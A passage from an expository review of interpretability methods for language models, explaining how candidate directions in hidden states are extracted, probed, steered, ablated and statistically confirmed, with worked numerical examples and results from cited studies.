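# How directions in neural network representations are selected and confirmed

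## Directions, probes and edits: the background

A large language model computes long lists of numbers to predict the next word of a text, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One common approach is to propose that a single direction in the space of these numbers represents a concept, such as the truth of a statement, or drives a behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. Researchers can then use the direction as a probe, by measuring how far the numbers lie along it, or make an edit, by pushing the numbers along it and checking whether the model behaves differently. Such studies usually try many directions and report on one.

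### Hidden states, layers and the case for directions

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token by itself. The hidden state is the vector of numbers that the network holds for one token after one layer. With details such as normalisation left out, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as

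h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where i is the token's place in the text, l is the layer, a is the output of attention and f the output of the feed-forward block. After the last layer the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next.

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so whatever layer 5 contributes along some direction is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because all layers share it, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats a direction found at one layer as a direction in the whole stream.

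Researchers look for directions rather than single numbers in the vector because a single number need not have a meaning of its own. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed combination of all the numbers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes one version of this hypothesis as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where the hidden state h is the sum of one vector for each concept present in the text. If that is right, one should be able to detect a concept by looking for its vector, and to insert or delete the concept by adding or subtracting that vector.

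The evidence for linear directions is good for some concepts and bad for others. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list reports of linear directions for concepts such as the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, truthfulness and political leaning, as well as counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The result can also depend on how the researcher phrases the concept. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear direction is testable only if it specifies a model, a place in that model, a feature and a dataset. They also distinguish the claim that a linear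 function can recover the concept from the hidden state from the claim that the model uses that information to produce its output, which researchers often conflate. Probes provide evidence only for the first claim, so testing the second requires an edit.

### Probes

A linear probe is a direction w whose dot product with the hidden state serves as a score for some label:

score = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

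To find a direction for a label, a researcher needs examples with the label and examples without it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses simple true and false sentences about, for example, which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means, and takes the hidden state at the punctuation mark that ends each sentence. Other studies take it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a random example with the label scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

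The simplest probe is the mean difference,

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average hidden state of the examples with the label and μ₀ the average of those without it. It takes one subtraction and no training. It also ignores how widely the examples scatter around their averages, and this can hurt, because two groups may have distant averages along a direction and still overlap heavily on it. The Fisher discriminant, which dates from 1936, corrects for the scatter:

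w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ is the pooled within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how the numbers in the hidden state vary together within each group. It is the sum of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over all n examples, divided by n − 2, where μ is the average of the example's own group. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to directions in which the groups are spread out and more weight to those in which they are compact. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that if both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no other score reaches a higher AUROC.

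There is a practical snag. A hidden state has several thousand numbers, Σ has a row and a column for each, and a study rarely has that many examples, so the inverse does not exist. Sadeghi and Becker get around this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix I first:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, rescaled to length 1

A very large λ swamps the covariance and gives back the mean difference, while a smaller λ lets more of the correction in.

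Many studies use logistic regression instead, which searches numerically for the weights that best predict the labels. Marks and Tegmark describe how the resulting direction can differ from the mean difference. If the direction for truth is not perpendicular to the direction for some unrelated feature, logistic regression tilts the probe to cancel that feature, whereas in the mean difference the feature averages out. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It reports averages from 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model down to 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two groups overlapped more. A probe that predicts well may still steer badly. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), unregularised regression probes were almost perpendicular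 to directions trained by intervention.

### Removal and addition

Let x be a hidden state and r a candidate direction, scaled to length 1. Removal deletes the part of x that lies along r:

x' = x − r(r · x)

Addition moves x along r by a strength a, which can be negative:

x' = x + a r

In a removal or addition test, researchers remove a direction from a model's representations or add one while the model runs, and measure how its behaviour changes. Removal is usually called ablation or erasure, and addition is usually called steering.

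Suppose that hidden states have two dimensions, and that three examples with the label have the states (7, 4), (4, 5) and (4, 3), while three without it have (4, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0), so the mean difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8).

A new hidden state, (5, 5), has a dot product with r of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so removing the direction subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this remainder with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so a probe along r can no longer detect anything. Adding the direction at strength 5 to (1, 1), one of the examples without the label, gives (1 + 3, 1 + 4) = (4, 5), which happens to match one of the examples with the label.

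Examples without the label have an average score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2, so a score of zero does not mean the concept is absent, and removal has pushed the hidden state past where such examples usually sit. A variant of removal restores this average score: x' = x − r(r · x) + r(r · μ₀), which gives (1.52, 0.36) here. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) call this affine directional ablation in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering methods.

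In the same six-point example, both groups scatter more horizontally than vertically, and the pooled covariance matrix has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Fisher correction therefore divides the two entries of the mean difference, (3, 4), by 3 and 1. This gives (1, 4), which is about 23 degrees away from the mean difference and closer to the vertical. The group averages lie 3.8 within-group standard deviations apart along the mean difference and 4.4 apart along the Fisher direction.

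### Where the edit goes and what else it changes

The researcher also has to decide at which layers and tokens to make the edit. Addition usually happens at one layer, since the residual stream carries the added vector onwards. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), who looked for truth directions, add at one layer and at every token. Siu and colleagues run a version of contrastive activation addition (a standard steering method built on the mean difference) that edits only the tokens after the instruction, while Sadeghi and Becker start at the last token of the prompt and continue from there. Removal usually covers the whole network, because if it happened at only one layer, later layers could put the same direction back. Yu and colleagues remove the direction at every layer and every token, both before and after the attention block.

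The strength a has no natural unit either, because hidden states are much longer in some models than in others. Sadeghi and Becker multiply a by the length of the hidden state, but they still used a reference strength of 0.1 for a LLaMA and a Qwen model and 0.01 for Gemma.

Any edit can change a behaviour if it is strong enough to wreck the model, and so researchers also check what the edit does to text that has nothing to do with the concept. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p₀ is the model's probability distribution over next tokens without the edit and p₁ the distribution with it, then

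KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) = Σ p₀(t) log [p₀(t) / p₁(t)]

with the sum over all tokens t. The side effect K is the average of this quantity over a set of neutral texts, and K = 0 means that the edit left the predictions on them alone. For a sense of scale, imagine a model that gives two tokens an even chance. An edit that shifts the odds to 40/60 has a divergence of about 0.02, and one that shifts them to roughly 29/71 has a divergence of 0.1.

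A side-effect limit is a cap on K. Following earlier work on refusal, Siu and colleagues discard any setting whose average divergence exceeds 0.1 on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Sadeghi and Becker instead adjust the strength of each direction until all have the same K on 200 neutral sentences from WikiText-2 before comparing their effects, so that no direction seems more effective merely because it disturbs the model more. They concede that directions that disturb the model equally on neutral text may not do so on the task itself.

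### From 160 candidates to one

Each combination of layer and token position has its own hidden states and therefore its own mean difference. Yu and colleagues trained a direction at each layer for each of the last five token positions. In a model with 32 layers, such as Llama-3.1-8B, the same scheme would give 32 × 5 = 160 candidate directions. Computing the mean difference, the Fisher discriminant and a logistic-regression probe at every layer and position would give 480. Trying six strengths for each, such as the whole numbers from −3 to 3 without zero, would give 2,880 possible addition edits.

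Searching inside the layers can increase the count further. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind a model's tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects. They scanned the residual stream and also individual attention heads, up to 1,920 in the largest model. The best score out of so many is partly luck. Some studies keep the search small for that reason or to save computing time. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, fixed one layer per model in advance for their main analysis, at about 44% of the depth.

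Most studies extract candidate directions from labelled examples, score each one, discard those that break a rule, choose the best of the rest and report what it does. Siu and colleagues, for example, compute a direction at every second layer between about 25% and 80% of the depth and try several strengths if the method has a strength setting. They discard settings that exceed the side-effect limit, keep the one that performs best on validation data, and report results from a separate test split.

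These steps require three sets of data. The researcher computes candidate directions from the extraction set, then uses the selection set to score them and choose among them. The researcher uses the confirmation set only to test the chosen direction. In the datasets Siu and colleagues use for steering, these sets contain 40%, 10% and 50% of the examples, which for refusal means 685, 171 and 858 harmful prompts.

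*Hidden Commitment* (2026) studies how models settle on one of two source documents. One direction for Gemma, which concerns whether the answer discloses the conflict, came from 777 rows. Its AUROC was 0.839 on the 260 rows used for selection and 0.820 on 259 held-out rows. Such a drop is expected when a direction is chosen for its high score on the selection rows. For a stricter version of the same label, however, the AUROC rose from 0.883 on 246 selection rows to 0.907 on 240 held-out rows. With only a couple of hundred rows in each set, there is enough noise for the AUROC to move either way.

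How a researcher divides the data matters, as well as how much goes into each split. Aamir and Bin Adil collected several conversations about each quiz question. If they had split the conversations at random, the same question could have landed in both splits, and a direction might have scored well by picking up on the question instead of the behaviour. They therefore assigned whole questions to the extraction split or the held-out split, using a fixed rule computed from the question's identifier, and ran every removal test on held-out questions. Sadeghi and Becker set aside an estimation subset and two further splits. To test whether some λ steers better than the plain mean difference, they choose the λ on the first of the two further splits and check the gain on the second. A researcher who chooses another λ after a disappointing result on the second split has used that split for selection,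 and needs fresh data to confirm the new choice.

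## Choosing a direction by how well it predicts a label

The way to choose among candidate directions that takes the least compute is to treat each one as a linear probe and keep the one that best predicts the label. A researcher runs the model once over the labelled texts and stores the hidden states. Scoring each candidate then takes one dot product per text, whereas an addition test needs a new run of the model for every combination of direction and strength. However, a high AUROC can come from the words in the texts or the flexibility of the probe instead of anything the model has learned.

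### What an accuracy has to beat

A probe can easily predict labels better than chance. If a hidden state has more dimensions than there are training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including labels assigned by coin flip. Testing on held-out examples detects this overfitting, but a probe can still score well on them by learning which words go with which label.

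Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising which label goes with each word. If the real task is to predict each word's part of speech, the control task gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be class 3 and "ran" always class 7. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points, while one with 93% and 60% has a selectivity of 33. The second probe is better evidence about the model, even though its accuracy on the real task is lower.

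A simpler control is to shuffle the labels among the examples and rerun the whole analysis. Doing this many times shows what scores the analysis produces when the hidden states have no relation to the labels. If a probe does nearly as well on shuffled labels as on the real ones, its score reflects how flexible the probe is. A probe that passes this check might still be using information that was already in the input words.

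A researcher can check whether a direction reflects something the network learned by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper uses BERT, an older language model from Google, with random weights, so it has learned nothing. It passes 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model, averages the hidden states over each sentence, and looks for a difference between positive and negative reviews. Some of the main axes of variation in the hidden states correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment with better than trivial accuracy in cross-validation.

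The correlations are weak and should no longer be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which a later section covers. The probe, however, can be accurate because even a random network gives each word its own starting vector. The random layers scramble these vectors without making them identical, so the probe can still detect that a review contains the word "awful".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a test. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on B random versions of the network and computes

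p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With B = 100 random networks, a trained network that outperforms all of them has p = 1/101, or about 0.01. With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, which is still low enough for a test at the 5% level.

With 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random networks, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the random networks. A third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The starting vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and random layers lowered this to about 38%. The last layers of the trained model scored about 25 standard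 deviations above the random ones.

A layer that fails this test may still contain plenty of information about the label, but it has no detectable advantage over random layers, which also pass on information from the words. Where the information came from matters to someone claiming that BERT computes sentiment at layer 8, though not to someone who only wants to flag negative reviews.

### The best probe and the best direction to add

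A direction can pass all of these controls and still have little effect in an addition test. Sadeghi and Becker measured this gap between prediction and effect using the family w(λ) from the previous section, which runs from a covariance-corrected probe at small λ to the mean difference at very large λ. They express λ in units of τ, the within-group variance averaged over the numbers in the hidden state, because raw values are not comparable between models (τ is about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and several thousand in Gemma). Setting λ = τ gives equal weight to the measured covariance and a featureless one with the same total variance. They tested 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference itself.

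The models were the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the probes classified answers to questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, as true or false. The steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the best false answer. For sentiment, the probes classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones. All comparisons were at the same side effect K on neutral text.

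In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. The best directions for steering were much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ.

The size of the gap was less consistent. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21–64% of the effect of the mean difference, and no direction in the family clearly beat it. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction chosen on one held-out split had 27–56% more effect on the other split.

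This last result depended on the texts. The sentiment probe had used the hidden state after 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matching texts for probing and steering. The table shows the effects in both versions, divided by the effect of the mean difference.

| Concept | Model | AUROC of best probe (original / matched) | Effect at λ = τ (original / matched) | Effect of the λ chosen on the other split (original / matched) |
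|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 / 0.958 | 0.21 / 0.29 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 / 0.962 | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 / 0.968 | 0.64 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 / 0.964 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 1.31 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 / 0.941 | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.56 / 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 / 0.964 | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.27 / 0.99 |

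With matching texts, the extra sentiment effect disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, and the sentiment probes became much weaker steering directions. Gemma's truthfulness result changed in the opposite way, mainly because removing the instruction from the prompt reduced the mean difference's effect by two thirds. Still, in all twelve rows of data, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

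Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the original experiment at ten depths, which gives 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. To allow for noise, they compared the range of λ values within one standard error of the best for probing with the same range for steering. The steering range lay further towards the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations, though the two ranges overlapped in four of those. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where adding the mean difference had almost no effect. The 60 results are not independent, since they come from three models and two sets of texts, and neighbouring layers hold much the same information. But the result also held when they rotated the hidden state towards the direction instead of adding the direction to it, in the four cases where rotation could reach the same side effect.

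### Why covariance separates the two roles

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first equals the concept, which is +1 or −1, plus some disturbance that has nothing to do with the concept, such as the length of the text. The second contains only the disturbance. Let the disturbance have variance 9, and give each number independent noise of variance 1. The mean difference is then (2, 0), and the within-group covariance is

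Σ = [10 9; 9 10]

The mean difference uses only the first number, where the disturbance obscures the concept, and its AUROC is 0.67. The Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹Δμ, which points along (10, −9), uses the second number to subtract most of the disturbance from the first, which raises the AUROC to 0.85.

Suppose that later layers use only the first number to produce the behaviour. Scaled to length 1, the Fisher direction is (0.74, −0.67), so adding it has 74% of the effect of adding a mean difference of the same length. Adding it also changes the second number, which does not help produce the behaviour and may disturb something else. The weight of −9 on the second number was useful in a measurement because it cancelled noise, but there is no noise to cancel in an edit.

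When the probe's score rises from one text to the next, the numbers change, on average, in proportion to the covariance times the probe. Here that product is Σ(10, −9) = (19, 0), which is again the mean difference up to scale. Sadeghi and Becker show that the product always matches the mean difference in this way for the Fisher discriminant. The best probe therefore points in a different direction from the pattern that goes with a high score, unless multiplying by the covariance leaves the direction of the mean difference unchanged.

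This does not prove that the mean difference is the best direction to add, since nothing in the covariance determines what later layers respond to. Sadeghi and Becker tested the simplest assumption, that only the part of an edit along the mean difference matters. The predicted effect of a direction, relative to that of the mean difference, is then

cos(w, Δμ) × (strength allowed for w) / (strength allowed for Δμ)

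where the allowed strengths are those that produce the same side effect. Near the best probe the cosine was 0.25–0.46, and the side-effect budget allowed only 1.3–1.5 times as much strength, so the prediction is a weak effect. Over the whole family the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.91 or higher in all six cases. The sizes fit less well. At λ = τ the predicted effect on truthfulness was 33% of that of the mean difference in both Qwen and Gemma, and the measured effects were 25% and 64%. In Gemma, part of the mean difference seems to matter for neither probing nor steering, which makes every cosine with it too small.

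### Choosing a layer

Accuracy is even less useful for choosing a layer than for choosing a direction within a layer. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the best AUROC for truthfulness in Gemma fell only from 0.968 at layer 21 to 0.964 at layer 27, but the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.05. In LLaMA, the AUROC fell from 0.946 at layer 10 to 0.937 at layer 28, while the steering effect fell from 0.46 to 0.01. The side-effect budget differed somewhat by layer, so the effects are not perfectly comparable. A plausible reason for the drop in steering is that information about truth stays in the residual stream after the model has finished using it. Steering for sentiment, however, remained strong in LLaMA's late layers. Accuracy can rule out the very early layers, where both probing and steering were weaker, but a researcher could not have used it to choose among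 the later ones.

Some rules choose layers from the geometry of the hidden states without running any edits. They use the displacements between paired examples with and without the behaviour. LayerNavigator adds a score for how well the two groups separate along the mean difference to the average cosine between each displacement and the mean difference. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes measuring how spread out the displacements are. The displacements are treated as points and connected by the shortest possible network of lines (a minimum spanning tree), and layers are preferred where the network's total length is large.

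They compared these rules on six personality traits in five models, using one, two or three layers at a time. When they edited all selected layers at once, choosing layers by group separation alone did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 15 comparisons, sometimes by a small margin. This agrees with the poor match between accuracy and steering across layers. The evidence for the new rule is mixed. A variant that first scales every displacement to length 1 beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. The main version won seven, tied one and lost seven. Using geometry to choose layers may save some computing time, but a researcher would still need to test the layers it suggests.

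### What recorded hidden states leave open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that there is a limit to how well a better statistic, computed from the same hidden states and outputs, can find the directions with the largest effects. They study candidate directions from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and a feature's activation is the amount of it in a given hidden state. A common way to find the features behind a behaviour is to rank them by how closely their activations follow it.

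In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives the word "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an importance test ranked first hardly changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues picked the example afterwards to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how common the problem is.

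The reason recorded hidden states cannot settle the matter is easiest to see with two prompts and two numbers:

1. Suppose the hidden states are (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the outputs are 2 and 6. The first number varies between the prompts and the second does not.
2. The later layers might compute 2h₁. They might also compute 2h₁ + 5(h₂ − 1), or 2h₁ − 5(h₂ − 1). Since h₂ is 1 in both prompts, all three formulas give exactly the recorded outputs.
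3. Every correlation, mean difference or probe computed from these records is therefore the same for all three.
4. Now add (0, 1) to a hidden state. The output changes by 0 under the first formula, by +5 under the second and by −5 under the third.

The records are compatible with any effect, positive or negative. The same argument applies to more prompts. The hidden states of n prompts vary in at most n − 1 dimensions, so the data do not determine the effect of an edit that goes outside those dimensions. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, and nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the observed dimensions.

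A study with tens of thousands of prompts could cover every dimension, but the extra data would not make a probe's slope equal to the effect of an edit. Guo and colleagues work out exactly how the two differ. They accept that a small sample does not show that hidden states in general vary in only a few dimensions. Their argument also allows the later layers to compute almost any smooth function, and stronger assumptions about that function would narrow the possible effects of an edit.

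Let F be the output as a function of the hidden state, for example the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient ∇F lists how much F changes per small change in each number. Guo and colleagues define the attribution α as the average over prompts of the edit's dot product with this gradient. For small edits, α is the average effect. A linear probe that predicts the output gives a rival estimate: multiply its slope by the average change that the edit makes to the probe's input. They call this the probe-implied change ρ, and show that

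ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual arises because a probe fits one straight line across all prompts, whereas a small edit shifts each prompt's hidden state from its current position. If the output is a nonlinear function of the hidden state, the slope of the fitted line can differ from the slope measured by the edits. The residual is zero if the function is linear or if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution with full covariance.

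The omitted-variable term arises when other numbers change along with the one the probe uses. Suppose two numbers are always equal, the model uses only the second, and the probe uses only the first. The probe's slope is 1, but editing the first number alone has no effect. The term also covers edits at tokens the probe doesn't use.

The covariance between the edit and the gradient is zero for addition because every prompt gets the same edit, but it can matter for removal because the edit is larger where the feature is more active. For example, say a feature has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 1 on one prompt in ten, and both are 0 on the rest. Removing the feature lowers the output by 1 on average, but multiplying the average activation (1) by the average gradient (0.1) gives an estimated drop of only 0.1.

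### Gradients as a selection score

Anyone with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient directly instead of guessing it from the records. One backward pass (the calculation that training uses to find how each number affects the output) gives the gradient for a whole prompt. The gradient's dot product with each candidate edit predicts that edit's effect, so scoring thousands of features takes little more computation than probing them.

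Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple arithmetic. They chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. They first took the features with the largest probe slopes and added small amounts of each. Attribution was closer to the measured effect than the slope was for all 380 combinations of feature and task. The slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

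Guo and colleagues also removed features one at a time. Among removals that changed the output, the gradient predicted the sign of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in 17–35%. The probe scored below the 50% expected from guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts zero for any feature that is never active there. In Gemma-2-9B, these made up at least 130 of the 457 features selected by the importance test. A probe that averaged over tokens fixed most of these cases but still overstated the effects.

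Finally, they compared the selection rules. They used each rule to pick up to ten features per task on one part of the data, then removed the whole set and measured the effect on held-out prompts. For every task in every model, sets of features with the largest attributions had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by mean differences in most cases. Compared with sets chosen by the importance test, their effects were larger on average in three models and smaller in Gemma-2-2B.

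This is good evidence that gradients find features with large effects, but it has limits. Guo and colleagues specified the comparison of sets before running it, but after seeing their overall results. They measured the size of the effect regardless of sign, which is close to what attribution measures. A feature that strongly affects an answer also may not represent the concept a researcher is looking for. Gradients also become unreliable for large edits. When Guo and colleagues added five times a feature's maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 65–74% of the features from the importance test.

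### Where prediction is the right criterion

Accuracy is still a good criterion when the purpose is prediction. A monitor that warns of false answers makes no edits, so its AUROC on new examples matters and the effect of adding its direction is irrelevant. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, choosing the mean difference for such a monitor because it steers better would have lowered AUROC by about 0.1 to 0.4.

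In their experiments, probes also transferred between models more reliably than steering directions. They fitted linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models on unlabeled neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. The two percentages measure different things, and the twelve comparisons share three models, so this is only a tendency.

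A monitor should also be compared with what one could learn from the model's output alone. Sadeghi and Becker trained a probe on PopQA, a set of factual questions, to predict whether the model would produce a correct answer in any of six attempts. Their baseline was the entropy of the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words. When they included questions the model declined to answer, the probe separated questions the model could get right from those it could not better than entropy did in all three models. But the probe was no better than entropy at separating wrong answers that the model repeated consistently from wrong answers that varied, so a researcher could make that distinction without using the hidden states.

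A monitor can also determine when to make an edit. Steering the models towards "I don't know" replaced many wrong answers but also some correct ones, so Sadeghi and Becker tried steering only on questions that the probe flagged. They wanted to keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors while losing at most half as many correct answers as when steering on every question. Qwen met this standard, with 84% of the gain and 29% of the loss. LLaMA kept only 65% of the gain, and Gemma lost so few correct answers when steered on every question that the result depended on a single question. With this method, one direction can be used to detect and a different one to edit.

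Researchers can also use accuracy to shortlist directions for more demanding tests. Guo and colleagues recommend using discovery scores this way. In their results, among the features that the importance test had already selected, attribution ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 cases. The importance test's own ranking did so in three cases and the probe slope in one.

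A shortlist can exclude useful directions if its cut-off is too strict. Researchers sometimes set a minimum accuracy before the experiment, as one study of sycophancy did (see "Designing a confirmation test"). In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment, a minimum AUROC of 0.9 would have excluded the mean difference in all six combinations of model and concept, even though no other direction in the family steered clearly better for truthfulness. A researcher who wants a direction for editing could instead use accuracy to drop the layers where no probe works, then test the mean difference at each remaining layer regardless of its AUROC.

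## What a removal test and an addition test each show

Probes and gradients can narrow the list of candidates, but to find out what a direction does, a researcher has to edit it and measure the behaviour. If deleting the component along r changes the behaviour, the behaviour depended on that component, at least for the prompts, layers and tokens tested. If adding a multiple of r changes the behaviour, an addition of that size is sufficient on those prompts, but the model may never use the direction on its own. The next section covers directions for which the removal and addition tests disagree.

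### Choosing a replacement value

A removal has to leave some value along r. For a single direction, the common variants all have the form

x' = x − r(r · x) + c r

where c is the new score along r. Projection to zero uses c = 0. Replacement by a mean uses c = r · m, where m is the average hidden state over some dataset, and the formula becomes x' = x − r(r · (x − m)). Resampling takes c from another prompt chosen at random. Counterfactual replacement takes it from an altered version of the same prompt, for instance one with different names.

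The choice matters because each variant moves the hidden state by a different amount. In the six-point example from the first section, r is (0.6, 0.8) and the average of all six examples is (3.5, 2), which has a score of 3.7. The state (5, 5) has a score of 7, so projection to zero moves it by −7 and replacement by the mean moves it by −3.3. The state (1, 1), which lacks the label, has a score of 1.4, so projection to zero moves it by −1.4, but replacement by the mean moves it by +2.3, towards the examples with the label. Every removal is therefore also an addition of r, with a strength c − r · x that varies from prompt to prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts zero and mean replacement on one scale of doses and marks which doses take a component outside its natural range.

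One response is to use only values that occur naturally. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, bases its evaluations on counterfactual replacement partly for this reason. However, a naturally occurring value can still be unusual in combination with the rest of the hidden state, and researchers have to design suitable counterfactual prompts for each task.

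Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. Only the performance lost to deletion measures how much the model depends on the component.

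Suppose the correct output equals the original score along r, and the loss is the squared error. The score is 5 on one prompt and 7 on another. Setting it to 0 on both prompts gives an average loss of (25 + 49)/2 = 37, while setting it to the mean, 6, gives an average loss of 1. Neither constant gives any information about the prompt, so 36 of the 37 units of loss come from using 0 instead of the mean.

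Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage:

c* = the value of c that minimises E[L(M_c(X), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the unedited model's output on a prompt X, M_c(X) is its output with the score fixed at c, and L is the loss between them. No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Resampling, for example, draws a constant at random, so its average loss is an average over constants, which cannot be lower than the minimum. Li and Janson search for the best constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. A single direction requires only one number, so a researcher could also try a grid of values.

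Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the least harmful constant, was compared with older methods on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero replacement, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean replacement. Most of the damage from the older methods therefore came from the values they put in, not from the removal of the component's information. Optimal ablation also ranked the components more like counterfactual replacement did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. These tests removed whole heads and blocks, so the percentages may be different for single directions. But if a behaviour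 still changes when a direction is replaced with the least harmful constant, a poor choice of replacement value cannot be the explanation.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can use

After a researcher deletes r, a probe along another direction may still predict the concept. To test whether the model depends on the concept, and not just on r, the researcher has to erase all the linear information about the concept.

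Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for a concept, deletes the directions that the classifier uses, and trains another classifier on what remains. It repeats this until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label, which can require deleting hundreds of directions.

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, shows that a single step is enough. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average hidden state. The argument from equal averages to useless predictors is short:

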